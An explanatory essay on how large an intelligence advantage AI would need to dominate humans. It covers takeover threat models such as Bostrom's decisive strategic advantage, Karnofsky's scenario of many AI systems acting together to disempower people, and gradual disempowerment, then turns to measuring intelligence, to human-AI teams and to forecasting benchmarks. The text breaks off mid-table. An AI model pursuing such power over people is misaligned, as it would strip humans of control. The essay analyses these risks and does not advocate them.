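# How large an intelligence advantage AI would need to dominate humans, and how general intelligence could be measured

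## What do "more intelligent" and "dominance" mean here?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which AI systems, instead of people, decide what happens to human societies. Many arguments that this could happen start by comparing humans with other animals. Gorillas are stronger than humans and tigers have sharper claws, yet the survival of both animals depends largely on what humans do. The usual explanation is that humans are more intelligent. If that is right, machines more intelligent than humans might gain the kind of power over us that we have over gorillas.

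The inference that more intelligent AI would dominate humans, as humans dominate gorillas, doesn't specify how large an advantage AI would need. Humans are far more intelligent than gorillas, and a machine that scored slightly above the average person on every test would not obviously dominate anyone. If some advantage would be enough, its size is hard to determine, partly because "intelligent" and "dominate" each have several meanings. An advantage that is enough under one meaning can be useless under another.

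### The species inference

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good defined such a machine as one that far surpasses everything the cleverest person can do intellectually. Good argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He called this an "intelligence explosion". He mentions control only at the end of the passage, where he calls the machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good favoured building such a machine, and the paper's abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early.

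The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the comparison with animals central to his argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He traced the human leap in cognitive ability to "relatively minor changes in brain size and neurological organization" since our last common ancestor with the great apes. Those changes let people think abstractly, share complex thoughts and build up culture over generations. The Oxford Martin School's page on *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the best-known form of the conclusion, that gorillas now depend more on human choices than on their own, and humans would depend in the same way on the actions of a superintelligent machine. *Superintelligence 8* (2014), from an online reading group on the book, gives a shorter version of the reasoning, that slightly better mental faculties explain human success, so substantially greater intelligence would bring extreme power.

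That last step doesn't give an amount. Even if the comparison between species holds, one case in which a small cause had a large effect doesn't show how fast the effect grows with the cause.

By "superintelligence" Bostrom means an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The book describes three forms, which the researcher Katja Grace summarised for the same reading group in *Superintelligence 5* (2014):

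- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, organised so that together they far outperform any existing human group.
- A quality superintelligence carries out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, without necessarily being faster or better at the tasks they can.

Bostrom expects that any of the three could eventually produce the other two. Until then, they are good at different things. A collective needs work that its members can do in parallel, while a fast mind can work through a long chain of steps in sequence. Speed and headcount also have obvious units, but as Grace remarked, it is not obvious how to multiply quality by a factor.

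The intelligence gap between humans and gorillas is mostly one of quality. A gorilla that thought a thousand times faster would presumably still not invent writing, and neither would a million more gorillas. So the species inference by itself supports a claim about quality superintelligence. The claim that machines would dominate through speed or numbers needs a further argument.

### Intelligence, capability and power

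General intelligence is the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of tasks and environments. Capability is what a system can do when somebody gives it a task and the means to do it. Power is the ability to change the world as one wants, and it depends on resources, position and allies as well as capability.

A restaurant owner's accountant is far better than the owner at tax law but may be hopeless in the kitchen, so skill at one job does not settle which of them has more general intelligence. Even if the accountant would score higher on any broad test, the owner still decides where the money goes, because the owner holds the lease, signs for the bank account and can hire another accountant. If the accountant became the only signatory and the only person who knew where the records were, the accountant would gain a good deal of power without becoming more intelligent.

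In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that debates about superintelligence conflate capability with power. They write that AI's effects depend on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate, which Narayanan and Kapoor attribute to knowledge and tools. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely, but for people to lose control, capability must first turn into power, and power must then turn into loss of control. They think people can block the first of these steps. Those who fear superintelligence mostly think people cannot, and focus on ensuring that a very powerful system has the right goals.

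Most of the dispute over how intelligent an AI would have to be to dominate humans is about how easily it could turn capability into power. A sufficiently persuasive accountant might talk the restaurant's owner into handing over the bank account, or might earn enough elsewhere to buy the restaurant. If capability converts into power easily, a modest lead could snowball. But even a very large lead might bring little power if owners, voters and armies hold on to their positions whatever the AI can do.

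Philosophers also distinguish two senses of power, which *Automatic Authorities* (2024) applies to AI. "Power to" is what a person or group can bring about, while "power over" is the power one party has over another. An AI system that designs vaccines may greatly increase what people can do without giving anyone, including itself, power over them. Dominance is a matter of "power over", so it depends as much on the weaker party as on the stronger one. No fact about an AI system alone could therefore show that it was intelligent enough to dominate.

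### Three outcomes that go by the name of dominance

Dominance here means that AI systems decide outcomes that humans, acting together, can no longer reverse. This excludes many cases in which AI makes decisions, such as software that approves a bank's loans while the directors can still switch it off and go back to loan officers. AI could come to dominate in at least three quite different ways, which require different capabilities.

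In one of them, a single system pulls ahead of everyone else. Bostrom calls the position it would reach a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a superiority large enough to achieve complete world domination. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that this is relative, because a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The system's lead has to hold against all its opponents at once, including governments, armies and rival AI projects.

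The discussion under Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) considered an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. One participant thought this was far too demanding, because a project might need only the most important part of the economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or might steal faster than the world economy grows. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that even a 10,000-fold rise would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output, and a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to rob everyone else unpunished. Without very rapid changes in capability, he saw little reason to think of AI as exceptional.

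These rough figures come from a comment thread and concern productivity, not intelligence, but they help show how much the starting point matters. By the same calculation, a project that began with a hundred billion dollars would need a 100-fold rise. Grace made a similar point about the atomic bomb, which another participant had offered as an example of a near-decisive advantage. The United States might have dominated the world with the bomb in the 1940s, but it was already a large part of the world, and a small group would have found it hard to do the same.

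In another scenario, no single AI system is far ahead of anyone. Karnofsky, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), imagines AI systems with roughly human skills, a population about as large as humanity's or larger, and the aim of disempowering people. That alone, he writes, would be "a civilization-level problem". Each system's intelligence advantage over a human could be zero, but the systems would need to be numerous and act together. Billions of AI systems that worked for different owners and got in each other's way would not meet this requirement, just as billions of humans seldom act together.

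The last scenario involves no fight. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humans could lose control through ordinary competition, without a sudden jump in AI capability or a coordinated bid for power. It argues that economies and states have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people to run them. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. As AI systems outcompete people in one role after another, firms that insist on close human oversight fall behind firms that do not. Income stops flowing mainly to workers, and a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to care whether its citizens have a say. People might stay rich in absolute terms and still lose their influence over where the economy goes.

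The advantage needed here is small but very broad. An AI system only has to offer better value than a human to whoever is choosing. Price counts as much as skill, so a system somewhat worse than a human employee but far cheaper could still get the work. But the argument by Kulveit and colleagues requires this to hold for almost every function in society, from management to art to companionship. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as a process with many agents and no single defining event, which makes it hard to name a level of intelligence at which it begins.

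One objection is that people would notice and resist. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the pressures reinforce one another, since companies that profit from replacing people can spend the proceeds on shaping policy and opinion. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, argues that such scenarios are too one-sided because feedback only makes things worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although people have often organised for and against new inventions. He does not show that resistance would succeed. But if it is strong enough to matter, being cheaper than people would not be enough for AI to dominate. The AI systems, or the people and companies that gain from them, would also have to win a political conflict, which would require a larger advantage.

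### Which humans, and with which tools?

Any claim that an AI is more intelligent than humans needs to specify which humans. Good's definition compares the machine with any one person, however clever. That is a poor guide to dominance, because the machine's opponents would be states, companies and armies. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses two different comparisons. It uses "human-level artificial general intelligence" to mean AI that roughly matches the median individual on most cognitive tasks, and "artificial superintelligence" to mean AI that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of experts on virtually everything.

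A system could easily meet the lower of those standards and still fall far short of the higher one. Organised groups are already a strong form of collective intelligence. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* places corporations closer to Bostrom's collective superintelligence than to his other two forms, though he reserves the term for something much more powerful than any existing group. Groups also have weaknesses that their members lack. In Grace's example of a shop chain faced with a thief, the employee at the door reacts no faster for belonging to a large company, and the company's intelligence can help only through procedures designed beforehand. So an AI might outperform an organisation at quick responses but lose to it at anything the organisation had years to prepare.

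The definition also has to specify which tools the humans can use. People with better technology can do more, which makes human performance, in the words of Genewein and colleagues, "a moving target". In the extreme case, humans could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it for the answer. To rule this out, Genewein and colleagues limit the humans to the technology of 2010. Their superintelligence must reliably beat tens of thousands of coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with that technology, and must do so in a tenth of the time or less. They also consider a definition that is probably stricter, under which a system is superintelligent if adding a large group of humans to it makes practically no difference to the results.

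Comparing AI with people limited to 2010 tools gives a workable definition of superintelligence, but the people facing an actual AI system would have the technology of their own day. Narayanan and Kapoor instead compare AI with people who can use AI, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than those people. Whether people with these tools actually keep pace with AI is an empirical question. The comparison also depends on who controls the tools, since an AI system adds to people's capabilities only while it does what they ask. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AI systems trying to disempower people could be the same ones that people rely on as their best tools.

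## Does "twice as intelligent" mean anything?

People often describe a machine as twice or a thousand times as intelligent as a human. Such multiples have no meaning on the two best-known scales for mental ability, IQ and chess ratings. They do make sense for some quantities close to intelligence, such as speed and cost, but these can give very different multiples for the same system.

### Scales with and without a zero

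The usual way of classifying scales comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946). It sorts them by how much the numbers on a scale can be changed while the scale still serves its purpose.

An ordinal scale gives only an order. Diamond scratches corundum and corundum scratches topaz, so the Mohs scale of mineral hardness puts them at 10, 9 and 8. The numbers 50, 9 and 8 would record the same order. The scale therefore shows that diamond is harder than corundum, but not how much harder.

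An interval scale also has equal steps, but its zero was chosen for convenience. The rise from 10°C to 20°C equals the rise from 20°C to 30°C, and both are rises of 18°F. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68° and 50°. Calendar years also form an interval scale, so the year 2000 was not twice the year 1000.

"Twice as much" is meaningful only on a ratio scale, such as length or weight, which has a true zero. Changing the units on such a scale only multiplies every number by a constant, so a plank that is twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimetres.

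Statisticians have argued about this scheme ever since. Velleman and Wilkinson object in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that people who rely on it ignore both the early criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. Whoever is right, "twice as intelligent" is meaningful only if the scale has a zero that represents no intelligence.

### How an IQ score is made

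The publisher of an IQ test gives it to a large sample of people and ranks their results. It then converts each rank into a position on a bell-shaped normal curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. Someone who does better than half the sample gets 100, better than about 84% gets 115, and better than about 98% gets 130. Pearson's *WISC-V Interpretive Report*, a sample report for a widely used children's test, describes a girl who performed as well as or better than about 92% of children her age. That rank corresponds to a score of about 121.

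An IQ score ranks a person relative to other people. Test publishers fit the scores to a bell curve, so a 15-point gap near the top may not represent the same difference in ability as a 15-point gap in the middle. Stevens classed intelligence scales as ordinal scales meant to approximate interval scales. The performance needed to score 100 also changes. For much of the twentieth century, raw results rose by the equivalent of about three IQ points a decade, and publishers reset the average to 100 with each new edition.

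The claim that someone with an IQ of 200 is twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 100 fails for the same reason as the claim about 20°C. If test publishers had chosen a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same two people would score 1,167 and 500, and the first score would be 2.3 times the second.

An IQ of 200 is also too rare to describe anyone. It lies 6.67 standard deviations above the mean, which on a normal curve corresponds to about one person in 76 billion. As the psychologist Warne points out in *What Does an IQ of 200 Mean*, that is roughly nine times the number of people alive. (Warne works for a company that sells an IQ test, but the arithmetic is standard.) Test data are scarce even at much lower scores. In *Extended Norms*, Raiford, Courville and colleagues (2019) report that only 16 of the 2,200 children in the sample for Pearson's test scored 150 or more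 on any composite scale. The publisher later extended the tables up to 210, partly using results from 108 highly gifted children. The highest full-scale IQ among those 108 was 162, so full-scale scores far above that are based on the formula for the curve.

An AI that answered every question correctly would get the highest possible IQ score, and so would any better AI. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) complains that the media mislead the public by giving AI systems human tests, and that nobody can clearly explain how wide the gap between AI and people is. IQ can't measure that gap once the AI is above the human range, because there are no people left to rank it against.

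Testers used to calculate IQ as a ratio, dividing a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplying by 100. Warne describes a girl known as J who, within days of her tenth birthday, performed like a typical 20-year-old, which implied an IQ of 200. That score meant her mental age was twice her actual age, which doesn't show that she was twice as intelligent as a typical ten-year-old. The method also fails for adults, since a 40-year-old with an IQ of 200 would have to perform like a typical 80-year-old.

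### The g factor

Another possible unit is whatever the various tests have in common. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in other, seemingly unrelated subjects. He proposed that a single general ability, which he called g, contributes to performance on every mental test, alongside narrower abilities specific to each. Psychologists estimate g from the correlations between tests.

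Those correlations come from differences between people, so g does not measure an ability that everyone has equally. Nearly everyone can learn a language, for example, and that ability is a large part of what separates humans from gorillas. g could therefore be a good predictor of who will do well at university and still leave out most of what matters when comparing species.

Stevens wrote that psychologists seldom need a zero point because people usually have a large amount of the attributes in question compared with how much they vary. He likened this to everyday temperature. A rise from 10°C to 20°C is only about 3.5% when measured from absolute zero (283 to 293 kelvin), even though the Celsius figure doubles. If intelligence is like this, a brilliant person might have only a few per cent more of it than an average one, and an AI with 10% more than the average person could be far beyond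 any human. Nobody knows where the zero for intelligence is, so these figures are only an illustration, but they show that an AI could have a large advantage even if its intelligence were only a small multiple of ours.

Even if g explained human performance perfectly, it wouldn't necessarily apply to machines. People have similar brains, grow up in broadly similar ways and mostly go to school, so it isn't surprising that their abilities are correlated. Engineers can build a machine with almost any combination of abilities. A pocket calculator does arithmetic faster than anyone but has no vocabulary, whereas a person who is quick at arithmetic probably has a better than average vocabulary.

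The same doubt applies to language models, though they are much broader than calculators. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) compared models' rankings on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles that many people treat as an intelligence test, with their rankings on LMArena, where users vote for the answer they prefer. Models that did better on the puzzles did not necessarily do better with users, and puzzle scores also poorly predicted performance on practical tasks such as answering questions and writing code. The paper concludes that evaluators should measure how broadly and reliably a model performs, and stop assuming that one hidden trait explains its scores.

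Their evidence covers only a handful of tests. Language models share training methods and much of their training data, so they may well have a general factor of their own. But researchers would have to find it by testing the models, and it might not match the human one.

### Elo ratings

Chess players use a scale that doesn't stop at the best human. The physicist Arpad Elo designed it so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results. If one player's rating is *d* points above the other's, then

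expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. For a gap of 400 points, 10^(−1) is 0.1, so the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91.

| Rating gap | Expected score per game | Points won for each point lost |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.76 | 3.2 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 10 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 100 |

Each additional 400 points between two players multiplies the figure in the last column by ten, wherever the players are on the scale. This makes Elo an interval scale, at least in principle, and gives it a clear advantage over IQ. Once chess programs became too strong for human opponents, they could play one another, and their ratings kept rising.

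The Elo scale still has no true zero. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would not change the gaps between ratings, or the predictions based on them. A player rated 2,800 is therefore not twice as good as one rated 1,400. At most, we can use the ratings to make claims about results, for instance that one player should score ten points against another for every point they lose.

Ratings also depend on who is in the pool. If every player improved by the same amount, no rating would change. If two clubs never played each other, a member rated 2,000 in one could be much stronger than a member rated 2,000 in the other. A program far better than any human gets its rating through a chain of games. It beats weaker programs, which beat still weaker ones, down to programs that people can play. The formula assumes that the gaps along this chain add up, but they may not if one player's style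 works unusually badly against another's.

A rating gap also depends on the rules of the contest. If there are no draws, a player rated 200 points above another wins 76% of single games but about 85% of best-of-three matches. A rating based on matches would therefore put them roughly 308 points apart, though neither has improved. In noughts and crosses the gap would vanish, because two competent players always draw, however clever one of them is. Ordinary chess ratings also assume that both players begin with the same pieces, so they are a poor model of an AI that starts with far fewer resources than its opponents.

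### Quantities that do allow multiples

Time, money and headcounts all have true zeros, so their ratios are meaningful. Stevens gave periods of time and the counting of pennies as examples of ratio scales. A system that does an hour's work in six minutes is ten times as fast at that work, and a company that runs 5,000 copies of it has five times as many as one that runs 1,000. A system that charges $2 for a job that costs $20 elsewhere is charging a tenth of the price.

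None of these describes how good the work is, but we can put a multiple on quality indirectly by comparing what each side needs to achieve the same result. If an ordinary engineer needs four test flights to fix a fault that a better engineer can fix after two, the better engineer is twice as efficient with test flights. This multiple is real, but it measures only efficiency with test flights.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured AI systems' skill at research in this way. It tested experimental taste, meaning how well a researcher with a given problem chooses experiments and draws conclusions from them. There were eight open-ended AI research tasks, and each attempt was allowed 40 hours of computing on a single AI chip. The researcher, human or AI, described each experiment in words, and the same AI coding agent wrote and ran the code for everyone, so that programming skill would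 not decide the outcome. The 24 human experts, at least two for each task, were not allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. The standard to beat was the best human attempt on each task.

If that attempt took 40 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model was twice as efficient. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient on average (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It was compared with a composite of the best experts on each task, a higher standard than any one person.

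The 2.3 is a true multiple, but it covers only a narrow measure of speed. Each researcher ran one experiment at a time, so it means reaching the same score in less than half the time on the same chip, not that a laboratory could manage with half as many chips. The multiples for different tasks often differed by a factor of ten or more, so eight other tasks might have given a quite different average. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the tasks, which is closer to real research, the multiple for an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, that drop could be chance, and the people it was compared with could see the scoring rule.

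The same attempts give different multiples in other units. Opus 5.5's final scores, regardless of how much computing it used, were only 1.14 times the experts' scores. Its average attempt cost $282, while a human expert's cost $9,123 including salary, about 32 times as much. The speed of progress also depends on the unit. The leading models' advantage in efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their advantage in final score has doubled only about every 14.6 months.

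The 1.14 ratio also depends on a chosen zero point, unlike a ratio of hours of computing. Jaffe and Sherburn measure each score from that of a deliberately weak solution they wrote themselves. Suppose that on some task the weak solution scores 50, the expert 100 and the model 107. The model is then 57 points above the weak solution and the expert is 50 above it, a ratio of 1.14. The ratio of their raw scores is only 1.07.

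Comparing the resources each side needs for equal results works only if both sides can reach the result. Once a model passes the best human score, the time it took to get there doesn't show how far past that score it went. Jaffe and Sherburn deal with this by comparing the newest models with a slightly older one, and that one with humans, much as chess programs' ratings depend on chains of games. If the weaker side could never reach the result, as with gorillas and writing, the multiple is undefined.

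A different test of research taste gives the opposite result. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to judge which of two AI safety research proposals was better, and scored them by how often they agreed with experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for human researchers. A later version, Fable 5.1, scored 1.72 on Jaffe and Sherburn's test, though with a wide margin of error. The two tests cover different skills, since Jaffe and Sherburn assigned the problems rather than testing the ability to choose between them. Scoring by agreement also can't show that a model has better judgement than the researchers, because the model would lose marks wherever it was right and they were wrong.

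### One system, three multiples

A hypothetical delivery firm replaces its human route planner with an AI system. The planner took 30,000 seconds, a little over eight hours, to plan each day's routes and was paid $300 for it. The vans delivered 1,000 parcels a day on those routes. The AI system takes 30 seconds, uses $30 of computing, and plans routes on which the same vans deliver 1,100 parcels a day. It is 1.1 times as good as the planner by parcels delivered, 10 times as good by cost, and 1,000 times as good by speed.

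If the firm needs only one set of routes each morning, most of that speed is unused, and a competitor with a human planner could deliver as many parcels by running 10% more vans. But if floods are closing roads every few minutes, the human planner's routes will be out of date long before they are finished, and the extra vans will mostly add to the queue at the closed roads.

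## Do humans with tools close the gap?

The delivery firm's competitor would do better to buy the same AI system than to run more vans. Its human planner would then have routes in 30 seconds too, and could spend the rest of the day on whatever the software handles badly. If people can always do this, AI could keep improving for decades without getting far ahead of the people who use it. The plan would fail if the competitor couldn't get the software, or if its planner made the software's routes worse or took hours to approve them.

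### The moving target

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, calls human-level capability a moving target, because the people AI systems would have to outdo also have the latest AI tools. For example, an autonomous AI system would make pictures much faster than a person could in 2015, but perhaps barely faster than a person could in late 2022, when anyone could use an image generator. She doesn't argue that people with tools would outperform AI systems. But if the gap is small, AI systems would gain power more slowly, and people would have more time to respond, for instance by subsidising human involvement in the economy.

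Her comparison is between an agent, which pursues a goal on its own, and a tool, which does a piece of work when a person asks for it. She concedes that an agent may have several advantages over a person whose tool has the same capability:

- There may be no such tool. Perhaps developers can't train a system to be that capable without also making it an agent.
- An agent knows the final goal and can take it into account at every step. A tool that does one part of a job doesn't know what the part is for.
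- An agent can use its own abilities more smoothly than a person can use a tool. People who are quick at mental arithmetic use it more often than people who have to get out a calculator.

Grace thinks the smoother interface matters mainly for quick, minor tasks. Mental arithmetic may save someone money on groceries, but it hardly helps with a large financial decision, because anyone making one has time to find a calculator. She leaves open how much the other advantages matter. If they are small, agents would still beat people with tools at rapid dealings with others and in fast-changing strategic situations, but people with tools could do most large one-off jobs, such as advanced science. People with tools also have an advantage in trust. An employer who can't tell what an AI agent wants has a reason to prefer a person with a tool, even if the agent does the job equally well.

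Narayanan and Kapoor go further and deny that AI is more intelligent than people who can use it. They argue that people can "subsume other intelligences into our own", so better AI also makes people more capable. They accept that people are slow but think speed doesn't matter for most work. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic systems for the fast parts and people keep control of the whole.

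A struggle for power could well be one of Grace's fast-changing strategic situations. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that people would automate the fast parts, as they do in a reactor. But a reactor isn't trying to outwit its operators, and engineers can anticipate most of what might go wrong with it. Their essay also leaves out military AI, where this problem would be worst.

### What does the human add?

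Chess players have the longest experience of working with software that outplays them. After IBM's Deep Blue beat him in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which each player could consult a computer. For some years, a person with a program could beat a program playing alone. Then the programs improved, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the person can now hardly do better than defer to the program.

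Arithmetic shows why this happens. Suppose an AI system gets 90% of yes-or-no questions right, a person gets 70% right, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 34 questions in every 100, and the AI will be right on 27 of those. A person with the final say must choose correctly in 79% of the disagreements to match the AI alone. If the AI improves to 99%, the person must choose correctly in 98% of them. Always deferring to the AI would meet either threshold, but the person would then add nothing.

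Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured how people alone, AI alone and the two together performed on many kinds of task. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. This tended to happen when the task was to make a decision. Combinations did better when the task was to create something, such as a piece of writing. According to MIT Sloan, they were also more likely to succeed where people outperformed the AI. Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, gives an example where the AI outperformed people. In a test of spotting fake reviews, AI alone was right 73% of the time, and giving people the final decision made the results worse.

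Those experiments used AI systems from before mid-2024. People helped most where they were better than the AI, and AI has since overtaken them at many tasks, so people may add less now.

Medical research gives some reason to doubt that. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study in which people and AI models made over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI were more accurate than either medical professionals or AI systems alone, because people and AI make different errors, which partly cancel out. Adding an AI model to a group of people improved accuracy, as did adding people to a group of AI models. This doesn't contradict what Vaccaro and colleagues found, because pooling separate opinions is different from giving one person a veto. The result suggests that a weaker partner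 can be useful if its mistakes differ from the stronger partner's and it doesn't make the final decision.

Even when people catch errors, checking takes time. A study of AI coding agents found that the agents produced more code but not more finished software, because human review had become the bottleneck (reported by Ars Technica and summarised in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire*, 2026).

Narayanan and Kapoor propose a different sort of teamwork. They think that if a person has to approve everything an AI does, either the person will approve things without really checking them or a less careful competitor will win. They prefer audits, automatic monitoring, limits on what each system can access, and cut-outs that stop a system when it misbehaves. People would then specify and oversee the work, and AI would do most of the thinking. A team like this could perform almost as well as AI alone,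 but the people would be contributing authority more than intelligence.

### How much room is there above the best humans?

How far AI could get ahead also depends on the task. Grace calls the room for improvement above human level "headroom". Noughts and crosses has none, because competent players always draw. She suggests that forks have very little, because a handle with prongs already does most of what people want from a fork. A superintelligent designer could improve forks faster than people do, but couldn't make one twice as good.

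Some very complicated tasks may also leave little room for improvement. In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny errors in the initial measurements grow until the forecast is useless. If the errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend a useful forecast by only about 20 days. A more intelligent forecaster with the same measurements would soon reach a limit. Grace thinks AI probably can't predict the weather much further ahead than people can.

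She expects more headroom where people use bad methods. People can hold only a few digits in their heads, for example, so it was perhaps predictable that calculators would be far faster at arithmetic. There is also headroom where thinking time limits how fast a job gets done and doing it twice as fast is twice as good.

Contests are unusual because success depends on being better than the opponent. An improvement that would be worthless in a tool like a fork can decide a chess game. But if both sides improve equally, neither gains an advantage. Grace imagines brilliant virtual prosecutors facing equally brilliant virtual defence lawyers, with trials ending much as they do now. Dominance is also a contest, so even if AI could never get far ahead in absolute terms, a small lead might be enough to beat people who lacked an equally good system.

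Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will far surpass humans, as it has in chess, at relatively few real-world tasks. In many others, they expect a high "irreducible error", meaning that chance plays such a large part that nobody could do much better than people already do. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

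### Forecasting

The usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the Brier score. For each question, it is the squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The forecaster's overall score is the average across all questions, and lower is better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

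The same formula illustrates irreducible error. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and nobody could know more than that. The best possible forecast is then 70%, and its expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. A forecast of 60% has an expected score of 0.22. If most questions are like this, even a forecaster who knew everything knowable would score only slightly better than a good human.

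AI forecasters have improved quickly. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported results from an earlier version of ForecastBench, a test that compares AI with people. The best model had a Brier score of 0.101, and superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, were still modestly ahead. The statistician Nate Silver had predicted that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best humans, and the economist Tyler Cowen had predicted one or two years.

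On ForecastBench at least, Cowen was much closer. By July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. The institute tested whether this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate and got a p-value of 0.41, which means that if they were equal, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, about 41% of the time. This result can't prove they are equal, and the institute says only that its results fit parity better than AI superiority.

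Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* gives several reasons for doubt. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a stake in the answer, but its complaint about the human scores is reasonable. The scores date from July 2024, when superforecasters answered one set of questions, working largely alone. Superforecasters normally discuss their forecasts and revise them as news comes in, and Good Judgment cites randomised trials in which teams consistently did better than individuals. The AI systems kept improving after 2024 and answered different questions, so the institute has to compare them with the humans using a statistical estimate, which it admits becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

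Good Judgment also objects to the questions. Half of them come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and the institute considers these the better test of judgement. But some are about sports, such as whether Messi will score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, rather than novel political crises. Forecasters also see the market's price and could copy it. One model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

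*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked how much the forecasters added to those prices. Of 527 entries, 442 were clearly less accurate than the market, and none was demonstrably more accurate after correction for the number of tests. ForecastBench runs some models both with and without the price. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and higher is better, these models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9.

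These were the benchmark's own basic models, not its leading entries. Cassi's system and the median superforecaster came closest to beating the market, and each did beat it if we consider its result separately from the other 525 tests. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, so copying can't explain why AI caught up with them. On the 57 of their market questions with known answers, the superforecasters were only a little more accurate than the publicly available market price, with a Brier score of 0.083 compared with 0.100.

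The Financial Times compared how well superforecasters, the market and an AI system predicted US Federal Reserve decisions. In an example Good Judgment gives from the results, the superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100% before the September 2025 meeting, while the market put it in the low 90s and the AI dipped below 90%. The Fed did cut rates, but a 92% forecast would still have a Brier score of only 0.0064, where 0 is perfect, so the market's lower confidence barely worsened its score. Good Judgment's stronger evidence is that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, while the AI relied heavily on market prices and did only as well as the market.

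#### Live tournaments

Tournaments avoid the problem of old human scores, because people and AI answer the same questions at the same time. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a seasonal Cup that anyone can enter. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported in September that an AI had won the Cup for the first time. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that AI systems held five of the top ten places in late August, while the summer Cup was still running. De Neufville works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company that came third in the spring Cup, but he describes these as "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head competitions.

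An entrant can rank higher in an open tournament than its skill warrants simply by answering a lot of questions. In the spring Cup, a bot that Metaculus had built on an older Claude model came 33rd out of 1,130. *AI forecasting in 2026* also ranks it against the 54 forecasters who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and it came 33rd there too. The 32 entrants who beat it were therefore all in that smaller group, and they made up most of it.

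Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments are a stricter test. Ten professional forecasters answer the same questions as the AI bots, which can't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combines the professionals' answers into one team forecast and does the same for the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals. A score below zero means that the professionals did better.

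| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
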